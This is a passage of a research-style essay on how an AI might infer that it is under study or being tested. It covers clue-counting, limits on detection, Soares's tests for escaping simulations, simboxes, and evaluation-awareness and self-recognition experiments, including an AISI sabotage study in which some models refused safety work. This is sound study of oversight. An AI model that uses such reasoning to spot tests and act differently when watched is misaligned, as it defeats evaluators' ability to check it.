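| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds of "AI" to "human" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 100 |
| Tasks arrive without a break | 5 | 1 to 20 |
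| Answers must be readable by software | 10 | 1 to 2 |
| Tasks follow a rigid template | 20 | 10 to 1 |

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of 10 in 11, or about 91%. Even the strongest clue would, on its own, have left the AI fairly sure it was human. This is why people who expect concealment to fail put so much weight on a long stream of questions. If each question brought an independent clue that only doubled the odds, seven questions would be enough to raise prior odds of 1 to 100 to better than even.

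### Clues with a common cause

The 91% is correct only if the clues are independent. Suppose instead that a single program produces the template and always adds the request for machine-readable answers. Suppose also that 40% of AI readers and 2% of human readers get the template, while 50% of AI readers and 5% of human readers get the request, with or without the template. Taken separately, the clues still have ratios of 20 and 10. But every reader who gets the template, AI or human, also gets the request, so once the AI has seen the template, the request has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is then 5 × 20 = 100, and the posterior odds fall from 10:1 to 1:1.

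So the reader should weigh each new clue by how much more probable it is if the reader is an AI, given the clues already counted. People and programs often forget to take the earlier clues into account. *Over Confidence in Naive Bayes* (2017) discusses a simple classifier that treats all clues as independent. If someone feeds it every clue twice, it becomes more confident although it has learned nothing new. An AI that made this mistake with the three clues above would get odds of 10,000 to 1.

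A reader of prompts can easily count the same evidence twice, because one decision by a developer can leave many traces. A developer who sets up an automated test chooses the template, the answer format, the impersonal tone and the absence of a name all at once. If a company that hires people for online tasks uses the same software, its contractors will see all of these features too. An AI that notices all four therefore has only about as much evidence as one of them would provide.

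Test questions tend to have a rigid format and real requests a casual one, so when researchers studying evaluation awareness train a program to detect whether a model recognizes a test, the program may only be detecting the format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by using all four combinations of source and format, including casual test prompts and real requests laid out like a benchmark. A model trying to work out its own situation would need similarly varied experience to learn how reliably format distinguishes tests from real requests.

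This also limits what follows from Cotra's point about redundant clues. Redundancy makes the clues hard to censor, but it doesn't make the conclusion more certain.

Dependence between clues can also make them stronger. A contractor might ordinarily be sent a 300-page attachment, or a question that needs an answer within a minute. But a question that requires reading the whole attachment in that minute makes sense only if the reader is a machine. An AI that weighed the length and the deadline separately would miss most of the evidence.

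An AI may not need to be sure that it is an AI under study before it acts on the possibility. Berglund and colleagues imagine that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious condition. He has good reason to look for the medicine as soon as he thinks, "Maybe this Brad Pitt is me!" Similarly, an AI that saw a 50% chance that it was an AI under study might already behave differently.

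### Where the starting odds come from

In the medical example, the prior odds came from counting the patients in the group. For an AI, they come from counting how often humans and AIs each receive text like this. The number of people in the world is irrelevant, since most of them will never read a briefing on how to make a chatbot more honest. If a company sends a briefing to ten contractors and also runs a model on it a thousand times, a reader that knows only this should start with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of being an AI.

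The group the AI starts from also affects which clues it may still use. If it starts from everyone who does paid work at a computer, all the features of its tasks count as new evidence. If it starts from the readers of this exact text, the count already reflects everything in the text, so multiplying by the template's ratio would count the same evidence twice. It could still learn from anything outside the text, such as having no memory of yesterday.

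An AI that doesn't know these numbers has to estimate them, and it might do so badly. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and in that text the word "I" nearly always refers to a person. Šekrst measured how strongly two families of small models default to speaking as a person. One of them, Pythia, learned from a collection of about 383 billion tokens in which the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs. Of 42,500 continuations sampled from a Pythia model, only 62 had a speaker calling itself an AI, and all of those were accidental.

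The other family, OLMo 2, was trained on newer text that includes conversations with chatbots. Before post-training, an OLMo model mentioned AIs in the third person in 29% of its continuations, but when Šekrst simply asked it a question about its inner life, it spoke as an AI only 0.8% of the time. Pretraining had taught it about machines that talk without giving it the habit of saying that it was one, which is roughly what we would expect from Perry's and Lewis's arguments.

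Post-training changed this mostly by example. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens in OLMo's example dialogues, compared with 0.28 in the pretraining text. After this training, the model spoke as an AI in about a third of its continuations. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, the share fell to about 5%. An AI without such post-training would need clues to overcome a strong presumption that it is human.

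### If "thinking machine" is not among the options

Bayes' rule divides belief among the hypotheses a reasoner has thought of and cannot supply new ones. An AI with no concept of a thinking machine cannot include "AI" as a hypothesis in the calculation above, so the clues can only shift its belief among the other hypotheses. A reader with no body and no memory of yesterday might decide that it is an amnesiac, a ghost or someone dreaming, much as the characters in GPT-3's stories did when they noticed something wrong with their world.

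The AI could also become very confident in a wrong answer, because the calculation only compares the hypotheses on its list. If having no memory of yesterday is a thousand times more probable for an amnesiac than for a healthy contractor, that observation will shift the odds heavily towards "amnesiac", even though both hypotheses are false. A careful reasoner might notice that even its best hypothesis made most of its observations very improbable, and look for another.

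A reader that has never thought of a hypothesis can add it later, whereas one that has given it a probability of exactly zero can't raise that probability with any amount of evidence, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Without the word "AI", a reader might get partway to the idea that it is one by describing itself as "something that reads text, writes answers and remembers nothing in between". Experiments would be needed to show how close actual models get to such a description when they have never read about AI. But the description would be enough for some practical purposes, since a reader that believed it could ask who was sending the text and what they did with the answers.

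## Is there a level of intelligence at which concealment must fail?

As a matter of logic, no level of intelligence guarantees that an AI can work out in all surroundings that it is under study. If it would see exactly the same things whether it was an AI under study or a human contractor, it cannot tell from what it sees which one it is.

People who expect concealment to fail can accept this and still doubt that any real developer could build such surroundings. In practice, the speed at which small flaws in the concealment add up matters more. A stranger possibility is that an AI could come to believe, correctly, that it is under study even if the concealment had no flaws.

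### The best that any reader can do

Suppose a reader is equally likely to be an AI under study or a human contractor, and knows how probable every stream of messages is in each situation. Its best strategy is to guess the situation that makes the messages it has seen more probable. It will still sometimes be wrong if the same messages can occur in both situations.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the mathematics for a closely related problem, which is to tell whether a person or an AI wrote an essay. The answer depends on the total variation distance (TV), which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ:

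TV = ½ × the sum over all x of |P(x | AI) − P(x | human)|

Here x is a possible stream of messages. TV is 0 if every stream is equally probable in both situations, and 1 if no stream that could reach an AI could ever reach a human. When the two situations are equally likely to begin with, the best possible accuracy is:

(1 + TV) / 2

When the total variation distance (TV) is 0, the reader is right half the time. The formula for the reader's maximum accuracy doesn't depend on its intelligence. Intelligence still matters because most readers fall short of that maximum, and a more intelligent one may notice a pattern that others miss. But only a change in what the reader observes can raise the maximum.

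A reader also needs to know what is normal in each situation, and this is easy to get wrong. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the figure fell to 11.6%. The detectors apparently reacted to predictable wording, which is common both in machine-written text and in the writing of people using a second language. An AI with a narrow idea of what human contractors receive could misjudge its own situation in the same way.

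To be completely certain, the reader would have to see something that could never happen to a human contractor, but almost any text could reach a human. Even the message "you are a language model" might come from a colleague who pasted it into the wrong window.

### Small differences and many messages

If TV is above 0, a reader can guess more accurately by seeing more messages. Suppose a clue, such as a request for an answer that software can read, occurs in 60% of messages to AIs and 40% of messages to humans, and the messages are otherwise uninformative. For a single message, TV is 0.2 and the best accuracy is 60%. A reader that sees many messages can guess "AI" if the clue is in more than half of them.

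| Messages read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 25 | About 85% |
| 101 | About 98% |

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) gives a general proof for testers who want to detect whether someone has tampered with an AI system. If the tampered and untampered cases differ at all, some event is more probable in one of them, and a tester who counts how often it occurs across enough samples can make the chance of error as small as they like. No number of samples helps if the cases do not differ.

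The same proof limits how fast evidence can build up, because the TV for a series of messages is at most the TV for one message times the number of messages. If a single message has a TV of one in a million, a thousand messages have a TV of at most one in a thousand, so the best accuracy after reading them all is at most 50.05%. If the gap for the clue in the table narrowed to 50.5% of messages to AIs and 49.5% of messages to humans, the reader would need about 42,000 messages to reach 98% accuracy.

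So a developer does not have to remove every difference, only keep the differences too small to detect with the number of messages the AI can use. The AI also cannot interpret its count without knowing the rates for AIs and humans, and knowing them to within half a percentage point would be hard for anyone.

The figures in the table also assume that the messages are independent and that the reader remembers them. Accuracy will stay at 60% if a single decision by the developer fixes the answer format for a whole project, or if the software clears the AI's memory after each message. A developer can therefore limit what an AI can work out by clearing its memory, but an AI doing research will then struggle with any problem that takes more than one message.

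### When the AI can run its own tests

Schnell contrasts a detector, which has only the finished essay, with a teacher, who can ask the student why they chose a particular example. The teacher can raise TV by choosing questions that a student who wrote the essay would answer differently from one who did not. An AI that can ask questions, run code or use instruments is in the teacher's position. Intelligence then helps in a second way, because a more intelligent AI can think of more revealing tests.

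Soares made the case for such tests in 2022, while criticising a plan to keep an AI permanently unsure whether it was still in training. The plan is meant to make the AI always behave well, in case it is in a simulation run by its developers and they are watching. Soares asked readers how they would know they had finally reached the outside if slow, individually dumb aliens had copied their minds and were putting them through a series of nested simulations.

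One of Soares's answers is that reality is the first place large enough to contain a plausible explanation of how the AI and its operators came to exist. It also contains far more computing power than the AI itself. The AI could check this by experimenting with moving fluids, whose motion takes an enormous amount of calculation to simulate.

People's reactions to the AI's actions would also be hard for operators to fake. Suppose a superintelligent AI makes some shrewd trades on a stock market, and people make a billion trades in response over the next 24 hours. The operators could easily invent a billion foolish trades, but they would struggle to invent a billion that reflect human-level thought about what the AI had just done. Soares suggested, with less confidence, that the laws of nature might be another sign. The program behind the video game Minecraft may well be more complicated than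 the laws of physics, so an AI in Minecraft might suspect that somebody had made its world.

The operators could try to fake the results of these checks by altering the AI's memory, so that it remembered finding a huge amount of computing power when it had found none. Soares proposed a defence based on factoring. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but working them out from their product takes an enormous amount of computing if they are large enough. An AI that supposedly had this much computing power could factor such a number, then build the answer into many of its other thoughts and actions so that they would go wrong if the answer was false. The operators would have to find and repair every failure.

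Soares conceded that deceiving a superintelligence in this way is not impossible in principle. But the operators would need such mastery of the AI's mind that they could instead build an AI they had no need to deceive. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, imagines simulators who have this mastery. If a simulated person noticed something odd, they could edit the person's brain, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation without the mistake. If the simulators always erased such observations, the inhabitants could not use them as evidence, and a superintelligent inhabitant would be no more likely to detect the simulation than a dull one.

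Soares's argument is therefore about what people can manage in practice, and it is strong for an AI that acts in the world. Each new ability gives the AI more ways to notice a discrepancy, and its operators have to anticipate them all. The argument is weaker for an AI that only reads text and writes answers. Such an AI cannot trade shares or stir a tank of water, and its developers can decline to answer its questions.

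Most of Soares's checks also depend on knowing what to look for. An AI that has learned about physics, stock markets and computers has some idea of what a real world should contain, but one that grew up in a small simulated world and had never heard of a larger one would be less able to tell that anything was missing.

### Worlds without computers

Cannell (2022) builds a proposal on this last point in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. A simbox (short for "simulation sandbox") is a simulated world in which developers would raise AIs from scratch and see how they treat one another. The AIs would live in a historical or fantasy setting with no advanced technology. Human judges would watch them and could read their thoughts, but the AIs would never receive the judgments. In the most elaborate version, one AI gains great magical power and must choose between ruling the world alone and giving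 its life to bring everyone else back from the dead.

Cannell expects the inhabitants to remain ignorant because they would lack concepts such as computation and simulation, and because their senses and thoughts would have developed to fit the physics of their own world. A cartoon world would look normal to someone raised in it. Cannell also argues that what a mind can achieve depends on the knowledge available to it. A genius like John von Neumann, born in a village around 400 BCE, might at best have become another Plato, but would more likely have been a farmer.

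Cannell directly challenges the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI will always work out its situation. If Cannell is right, an AI could be capable of superhuman thought and still not suspect that it was running on a computer, because it had none of the knowledge that would lead it to that conclusion.

But an inhabitant that doesn't know what a computer is could still suspect that someone is studying it. Cannell thinks religion is the greater difficulty in designing these worlds. People who had never seen a computer repeatedly came to believe that someone was watching them and would reward or punish them after death. An AI with this belief would have a reason to behave well whatever its real motives, which would spoil the test much as recognising an ordinary safety test does.

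Cannell adds that such religions are closer to the truth for a simulated being than the alternatives. To avoid them, designers would need to write belief systems without divine judgment, or with judgment unrelated to kindness. Cannell finds some encouragement in Confucianism and Greek philosophy. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a shorter case for the same kind of project, also says it is crucial that the AI believes nobody outside is watching or judging it.

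Religious history is weak evidence that the inhabitants could deduce their situation, because believers may have been wrong and people have reasons other than evidence to believe in a watchful god. But it does suggest that an AI could guess that someone is watching without having any of the technical concepts, and might then act on that guess.

The inhabitants' ignorance prevents them from doing alignment research on neural networks, but Cannell does not intend them to do it. The developers learn by watching the AIs, not by asking them for help. A successful simbox would therefore be a counterexample to the strong claim, but would leave open the restricted claim, which concerns only AIs that can do useful alignment research.

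### Researchers who believe they are human

A developer who wanted such research could compromise by giving the AI modern knowledge of AI systems but training it to believe that it is a human researcher. The AI would then have all the concepts it needed to describe its situation correctly, but would firmly believe that the description did not apply to it.

Training can change how a model presents itself, sometimes through data that seems barely relevant. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that training on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century. The researchers automated the search for similar cases and found 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. A developer might be able to instil a human identity this way without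 stating it, but a model that answers as if it were human does not necessarily reason from that belief when it solves a problem.

An AI that was good at alignment research might also recognise the method. Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 of the datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would produce. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%, where guessing would have given 50%. A model with this skill could apply the same reasoning to its own training.

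A false belief would also have to survive the evidence. Suppose training leaves an AI convinced, at odds of a million to one, that it is human. In the earlier example, the clue appears in about 60% of the messages an AI sees and 40% of those a human sees. Each message with the clue therefore multiplies the odds of being an AI by 1.5, and each message without it divides them by 1.5. After roughly 170 messages, the AI's million-to-one odds would typically have fallen to even. Starting at a billion to one would add only about 85 messages.

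This assumes that the AI updates as Bayes' rule requires. People with a strong sense of who they are tend to explain away evidence against it, and an AI trained to believe it is human might do the same. But an AI that explains away inconvenient evidence about itself may also do so in its research.

### Believing the truth without any clues

Now suppose the concealment is perfect. The AI believes it is a human alignment researcher, and nothing it sees is more probable for an AI than for a human. The accuracy formula gives it a 50% chance of guessing right, but only because the formula assumes the two situations are equally likely to begin with. If a company employs one human researcher and runs 999 AIs with the same experiences and beliefs, and all 1,000 guess "I am an AI", 999 of them will be right.

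Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, argues that the human and the AIs must think this way to be rational. In his example, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has created an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate does not surrender, the Force will torture him. Both remember growing up as Dr. Evil. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be either one, and should therefore surrender.

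To show that the odds should be exactly even, Elga describes a man called Al, who knows that researchers will duplicate him while he sleeps. They will also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, but the result will not affect the duplication. In the morning Al and his duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. According to Elga, Al should then accept three claims:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
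2. If he learned that he was Al, the probability of heads would still be 10%.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, the probability of heads would still be 10%.

The second claim implies that "tails and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". The third implies that "tails and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". So if the coin landed tails, Al is equally likely to be either person. The first claim makes tails 90% probable, which gives 45% to each tails possibility and leaves 5% for each heads possibility. Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al.

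Elga supports the third claim with a variation in which the coin decides who wakes up. If it lands heads, only Al wakes, and if it lands tails, only the duplicate does. Al knew beforehand that someone would wake up in this state however the coin landed, so he learns nothing about the coin by waking up.

Elga's principle applies only to duplicates that one believes exist. Most people need not worry that they might be a brain in a vat, since they have no reason to think there are any such brains. Elga borrows a story from the philosopher Hartry Field about someone who does have a reason. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that they are all connected to a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of them are having exactly his experiences, he should wonder whether he is one of them.

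An AI that believed it was a human alignment researcher could have reason to suspect that it was an AI under study if its work included studying AIs with the same belief. It would only have to know that many such AIs existed, even if nothing in its own experience seemed out of place.

Bostrom's simulation argument applies the same reasoning to everyone. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive long enough to acquire vast computing power, and let *N* be the average number of simulations of its ancestors that each of these goes on to run. If each simulation contains about as many people as the original history, the fraction of all people who are simulated is:

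fN / (fN + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred gets that far and each of those runs a million simulations on average, *fN* is 10,000 and about 99.99% of people are simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation gets that far, almost no civilisation that gets that far wants to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

The last step needs a principle like Elga's, but Bostrom's version covers people who are not exact duplicates. If 30% of the population carries a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, even though your life differs from everyone else's. Similarly, an AI and a human contractor might have quite different memories, but counting would still be appropriate if neither knew of any connection between those memories and being an AI.

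Counting gets harder if the AI is unsure whether the copies exist. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a company runs 999 copies of a human researcher, and a 90% chance that there is only the human. One approach keeps the chance that the copies exist at 10%, which makes the AI about 10% confident that it is a copy. The other raises that chance because a world with copies contains many more minds like the AI's, which makes the AI about 99% confident.

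The same dispute arises in philosophy over the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. Elga and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) both hold that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of one third, and their reasoning leads to the 99%. Those who think she should stay at one half typically favour the 10%.

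### Does counting tell you who you are?

The main objection to this kind of counting is that rationality does not require it. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, separates two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake up without a clock, you do not know the time, but some physical process determined when you woke, so you can estimate it from what you know about sleep. With Dr. Evil and his duplicate, all the physical facts are already known, and no process placed "you" in one of the two bodies, so the 50% does not estimate anything. Adlam concludes that Dr. Evil may divide his confidence in any consistent way. The simulation argument would then permit us to believe that we are simulated, but could not require it.

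Adlam also rejects Elga's use of the variation in which only one person wakes up. In that variation, the coin toss determines who wakes up, so the uncertainty is ordinary. When both people wake up, nothing determines which of them you are, so Elga is not entitled to apply the 10% to that case.

Bostrom defends counting with a betting argument. If almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, almost everyone wins. Adlam replies that in such cases the odds a person accepts reflect only what they want. Someone who wants as many of the reasoners as possible to be right should bet with the majority, but Dr. Evil might care only about what happens to the original.

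Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually involve confusing uncertainty with risk. Knowing that a coin is fair is different from having no idea which way it will land, and only the first clearly calls for a probability of 50%. Weatherson also points out that, on some theories of knowledge, a person who really has hands has evidence that a brain in a vat lacks, even if everything seems the same to both. On these theories, a human researcher might be entitled to ignore the possibility of being an AI. This would not help a developer much, because an AI that reasoned the same way would be wrong, and a capable AI might realise that it could be in that position.

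Adlam's objection is strongest for exact duplicates, and an actual AI researcher would probably not be one. If a company's software sends some tasks to people and others to models, a physical process does decide who reads each task, and its past behaviour is ordinary evidence. Adlam accepts this kind of reasoning, for example when a driver estimates how fast each lane of a motorway is moving by treating themselves as a random sample of all drivers on it. An AI that knew models handled 99% of such tasks would therefore have good reason to think it was a model, whatever the right view of the Dr. Evil case.

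A developer who removed every clue from the AI's messages would still have to hide how many AIs were doing this kind of work. That number is general information and easy to come across in a field that studies how companies use AI.

### What makes the research useful

Schnell notes that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, as long as the detector keeps everything it had before. Likewise, each fact that a developer adds to an AI's inputs either raises TV or leaves it unchanged. To get useful research without the AI working out that it is under study, the developer would have to find facts that help with the work and are just as likely to reach a human contractor.

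Many facts about AI seem to meet this condition. For example, a contractor could easily have a paper on chatbots that flatter their users. But even if the paper leaves TV unchanged, the AI can get closer to the ceiling by learning from it what messages to AIs look like and how companies use them. An inhabitant of a simbox could receive the 60% clue in many messages and learn nothing from it, while an alignment researcher might know exactly what it meant.

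Facts about the latest systems are especially revealing because the AI may be one of them. If a report describes a model that overuses certain phrases and makes a characteristic mistake in long calculations, an AI of the same kind may find that the description fits its own answers, while a human contractor probably will not.

A developer could avoid this by giving the AI only older systems to study, or simplified ones invented for the purpose. But methods that work on these may fail on a new system, and someone would have to study the new one to find out.

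## Which alignment research tasks reveal the AI's situation?

The restricted claim, that any AI able to do useful alignment research can work out that it is an AI under study, may be true of some kinds of research and false of others. A mathematician can prove a theorem without knowing what it is for, but an AI that reads logs of a misbehaving chatbot might be reading a record of its own behavior.

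AI systems already do much of this research. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic uses its Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents on the company's systems, and assess whether newly trained models are aligned. To test such assessments, they trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

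An AI that has read such a report and then receives one of these jobs has some reason to think it is a model, even before it looks at any details.

### What each task has to disclose

| Task | What the worker needs | What this suggests about the worker | What a developer could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem about abstract agents | Definitions, assumptions and the statement to prove | Almost nothing | The word "agent" and the purpose |
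| Interpreting a small model | The model's internal numbers and the text it was reading | Someone is studying language models | The model's name and maker |
| Debugging training code | The code and the error messages | Possibly the date and the company | Names, comments and most of the surrounding code |
| Writing tests for a frontier model | What the model can do and how people use it | What a test looks like, and so whether this might be one | The model's name, but not its habits |
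| Reading transcripts of a model that may be oneself | The transcripts | Possibly which company's model the worker is | Names and dates, but not style |

A human doing the same research task would need the same information, so most of it is weak evidence that the reader is an AI. The information is more useful to a reader that already suspects it is an AI and wonders which company made it or whether someone is testing it.

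Mathematics is the easiest to disguise. Suppose a machine could carry out a plan whose value to its owner is *U*, which the owner knows and the machine does not. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or let the owner decide, and the owner will approve the plan only if *U* is positive. The claim that the machine never does worse by letting the owner decide comes down to an inequality:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

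Here E means the average over all possible values of *U*. If *U* is equally likely to be 10 or −20, acting is worth −5 on average and switching off is worth 0. Asking is worth 5 on average, because the owner approves the good plan and stops the bad one. A developer could send the AI only the inequality to prove, which a statistics student might get as homework, and use a program to check the proof.

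The main weakness of the result is that real owners are sometimes wrong about *U*, and an AI that saw only the inequality could not point this out. Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking about it. Choosing good assumptions is conceptual and depends on the purpose that the developer removed. So the restricted claim looks false for a single proof, but more plausible for deciding what to prove.

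Some interpretability work is almost as easy to disguise. Researchers record how strongly one part of a small model responds to each of many passages, then ask what the high-scoring passages have in common. An AI could identify the common feature without knowing where the scores came from. But like a human researcher, it would have to know that it was looking at a language model to explain how several parts of the model combine to produce an answer.

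When an AI is asked to debug training code, the code can accidentally reveal details about its situation. Library versions indicate roughly when the code was written, and code written for tens of thousands of chips probably comes from one of the few companies that could run it. If the bug is in the program that scores a model's answers, the AI also sees what the people training that model check for. An engineer can often avoid revealing this by reducing the code to twenty lines, with neutral names, that produce the same error. But some errors appear only at full scale, and the reduction can be most of the work of finding the bug.

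An AI that debugs code usually has to run it. Unlike a human colleague, it typically runs code by writing structured requests that software turns into commands. A developer could disguise this by giving the AI something that looks like an ordinary terminal.

### Writing tests for a model like oneself

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI doing this kind of work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers built on Petri, a tool in which one model tests another by inventing the user's messages and the results of any software the tested model tries to use. The tester, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received a detailed description of each scenario and, in most cases, an instruction to look for misbehaviour. If the tested model said it suspected a test, the tester could rewind the conversation and try something else. The researchers also tested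 Sonnet 4.5, so in some runs it was testing itself.

Without enough guidance, the tester could invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. To make the tests more realistic, the researchers inspected the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and copied its tools and the pattern of its requests. Sonnet 4.5 judged the new version less test-like than the original in 74% of comparisons. A tester therefore needs to know a lot about how a company deploys its model, and hiding the model's name from a tester that knows this would not conceal much.

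The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models would sabotage safety research. They had four models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5) act as research assistants inside an AI company. The tasks included generating training data, summarising experiments, and choosing monitors to flag suspicious use. Some had ordinary aims, such as making a model better at mathematics, while others were sensitive, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the model to be changed was the assistant itself.

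None of the four models sabotaged the work, although Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do it. The researchers also tested whether the models could tell the simulation from real work. They took logs of their own use of Claude Code, had the simulation reproduce the same tasks, and asked the models which of two logs, one real and one simulated, was the test. Most did worse than chance. The early Opus 4.5 did best and was right 62% of the time.

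The three Claude models were much better at identifying the sabotage scenarios. Their reasoning often mentioned that the task was sensitive and the stakes were high, so the subject revealed the test more than the quality of the simulation did. A real task on the same subject might therefore make a model wrongly suspect a test. If companies also give models such work for real, this kind of clue is weak evidence of whether a particular piece of safety research is a test.

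Models raised the possibility that they were in a test less often when nobody asked. Across the scenarios, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% of cases with written reasoning. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. Ordinary research aims prompted fewer mentions than sensitive ones, and the early Opus 4.5 was generally more suspicious when it was the model to be changed.

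All four models already knew they were AIs, so the experiment only measured whether they could recognise a test. They are also about a year older than the best current models, and Souly and colleagues expected later models to recognise the scenarios more easily.

### Can a model recognise its own writing?

An AI that checks transcripts for dishonesty has to read them. The developer can remove names and dates, but rewriting the text to hide its style might also remove the evidence of dishonesty. If the developer leaves the style unchanged, what the AI can learn about itself depends on whether it can recognise its own writing.

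Early experiments on whether models can recognize their own writing had conflicting results. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own news summaries from human ones. Laine and colleagues found that several models could pick out their own text when it appeared beside a person's. But when Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answer from a list, the models mostly chose the one they rated best.

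Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found that models had almost no ability to recognize their own writing. They had ten models write 100 texts each, then asked every model whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. When the models had to choose the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, barely better than random guessing. For the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-5 once ruled itself out on the mistaken grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

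*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the disagreement. The researchers tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, code and answers to safety questions, and found that the results depended heavily on the set-up. Models recognised their own writing better when they could compare two texts than when they saw only one. They also tended to claim whichever text seemed better, so a strong model looked good at recognising itself when the other text came from a weak one. To allow for this, the researchers estimated each model's accuracy if both writers had equal ratings from human voters. Average accuracy was about 60% for pairs and 54% for single texts, compared with 50% for guessing.

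An AI reading transcripts usually sees them one at a time. If it correctly judged whether each transcript was its own 54% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would typically need about 180 transcripts from one model to go from even odds to ten-to-one odds on whether that model was itself. In practice its mistakes would be correlated, because an AI that mistakes good writing for its own will keep doing so.

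The newest models are much better at a related task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 other models and asked which model had written each. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It named the exact model for 64% of texts by three older models, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, for which it usually named an earlier model from the same company.

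This suggests that a current AI that knows who made it could often tell that the transcripts came from one of its maker's models, but not that they came from its own version. It could also get the company wrong. Fable 5.2 attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, possibly because Kimi's developers had trained it on Claude's outputs.

### Reading one's own answers

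An AI that believes it is human can use the same skill to check, by reading its own last answer as if a stranger had written it. In Desai and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. On those figures, the verdict "an AI wrote this" is more than 9,000 times as probable for an AI's text as for a person's. If an AI started with odds of a million to one that it was human, a single such verdict would reduce them to about a hundred to one.

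This estimate is rough because it depends on one false alarm. The ratio would also be much lower if human colleagues used chatbots to write their reports. If a fifth of their reports read like an AI's, the ratio would fall to about five. Checking more answers would not help much, because the same writer produced them all.

Even so, this clue is hard to remove by changing the task, because it comes from the AI's answers, not its instructions. The developer could ask only for code or formal proofs, hide the AI's earlier answers from it, or train it to write more like a person. In the experiment from *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, models depended on the chat software's labels. Relabelling the answers as someone else's would be less reliable than it seemed there, because a model that can recognise AI writing does not need the label.

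An AI can also recognise who wrote a task from its style. Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 46% of a set of new papers on language processing. It also identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. On the texts published online, it was right 87% of the time when it was at least 25% confident in a name. So an unsigned briefing by a well-known alignment researcher may still reveal its author, and having an AI rewrite it first only partly prevents this.

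A model may also react to its own writing without being able to report that it recognises it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read answers to the same 20 prompts and measured the entropy of their next-word predictions. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next word and rises as it spreads probability more evenly across possible words. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Llama-3.1-70B did not show it before post-training.

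In another experiment, the researchers asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but wrote the opening words "Haggis is" for it. Afterwards, Llama could often report that someone else had started its answer. It stopped reporting this when the researchers edited its internal record of the question so that the question seemed to have been about haggis. The edit did not change the part of the model that tracks surprise, which affects entropy. So when a model says it didn't write a text, that does not show that it treats the text like anyone else's.

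### Recognising a text and favouring it

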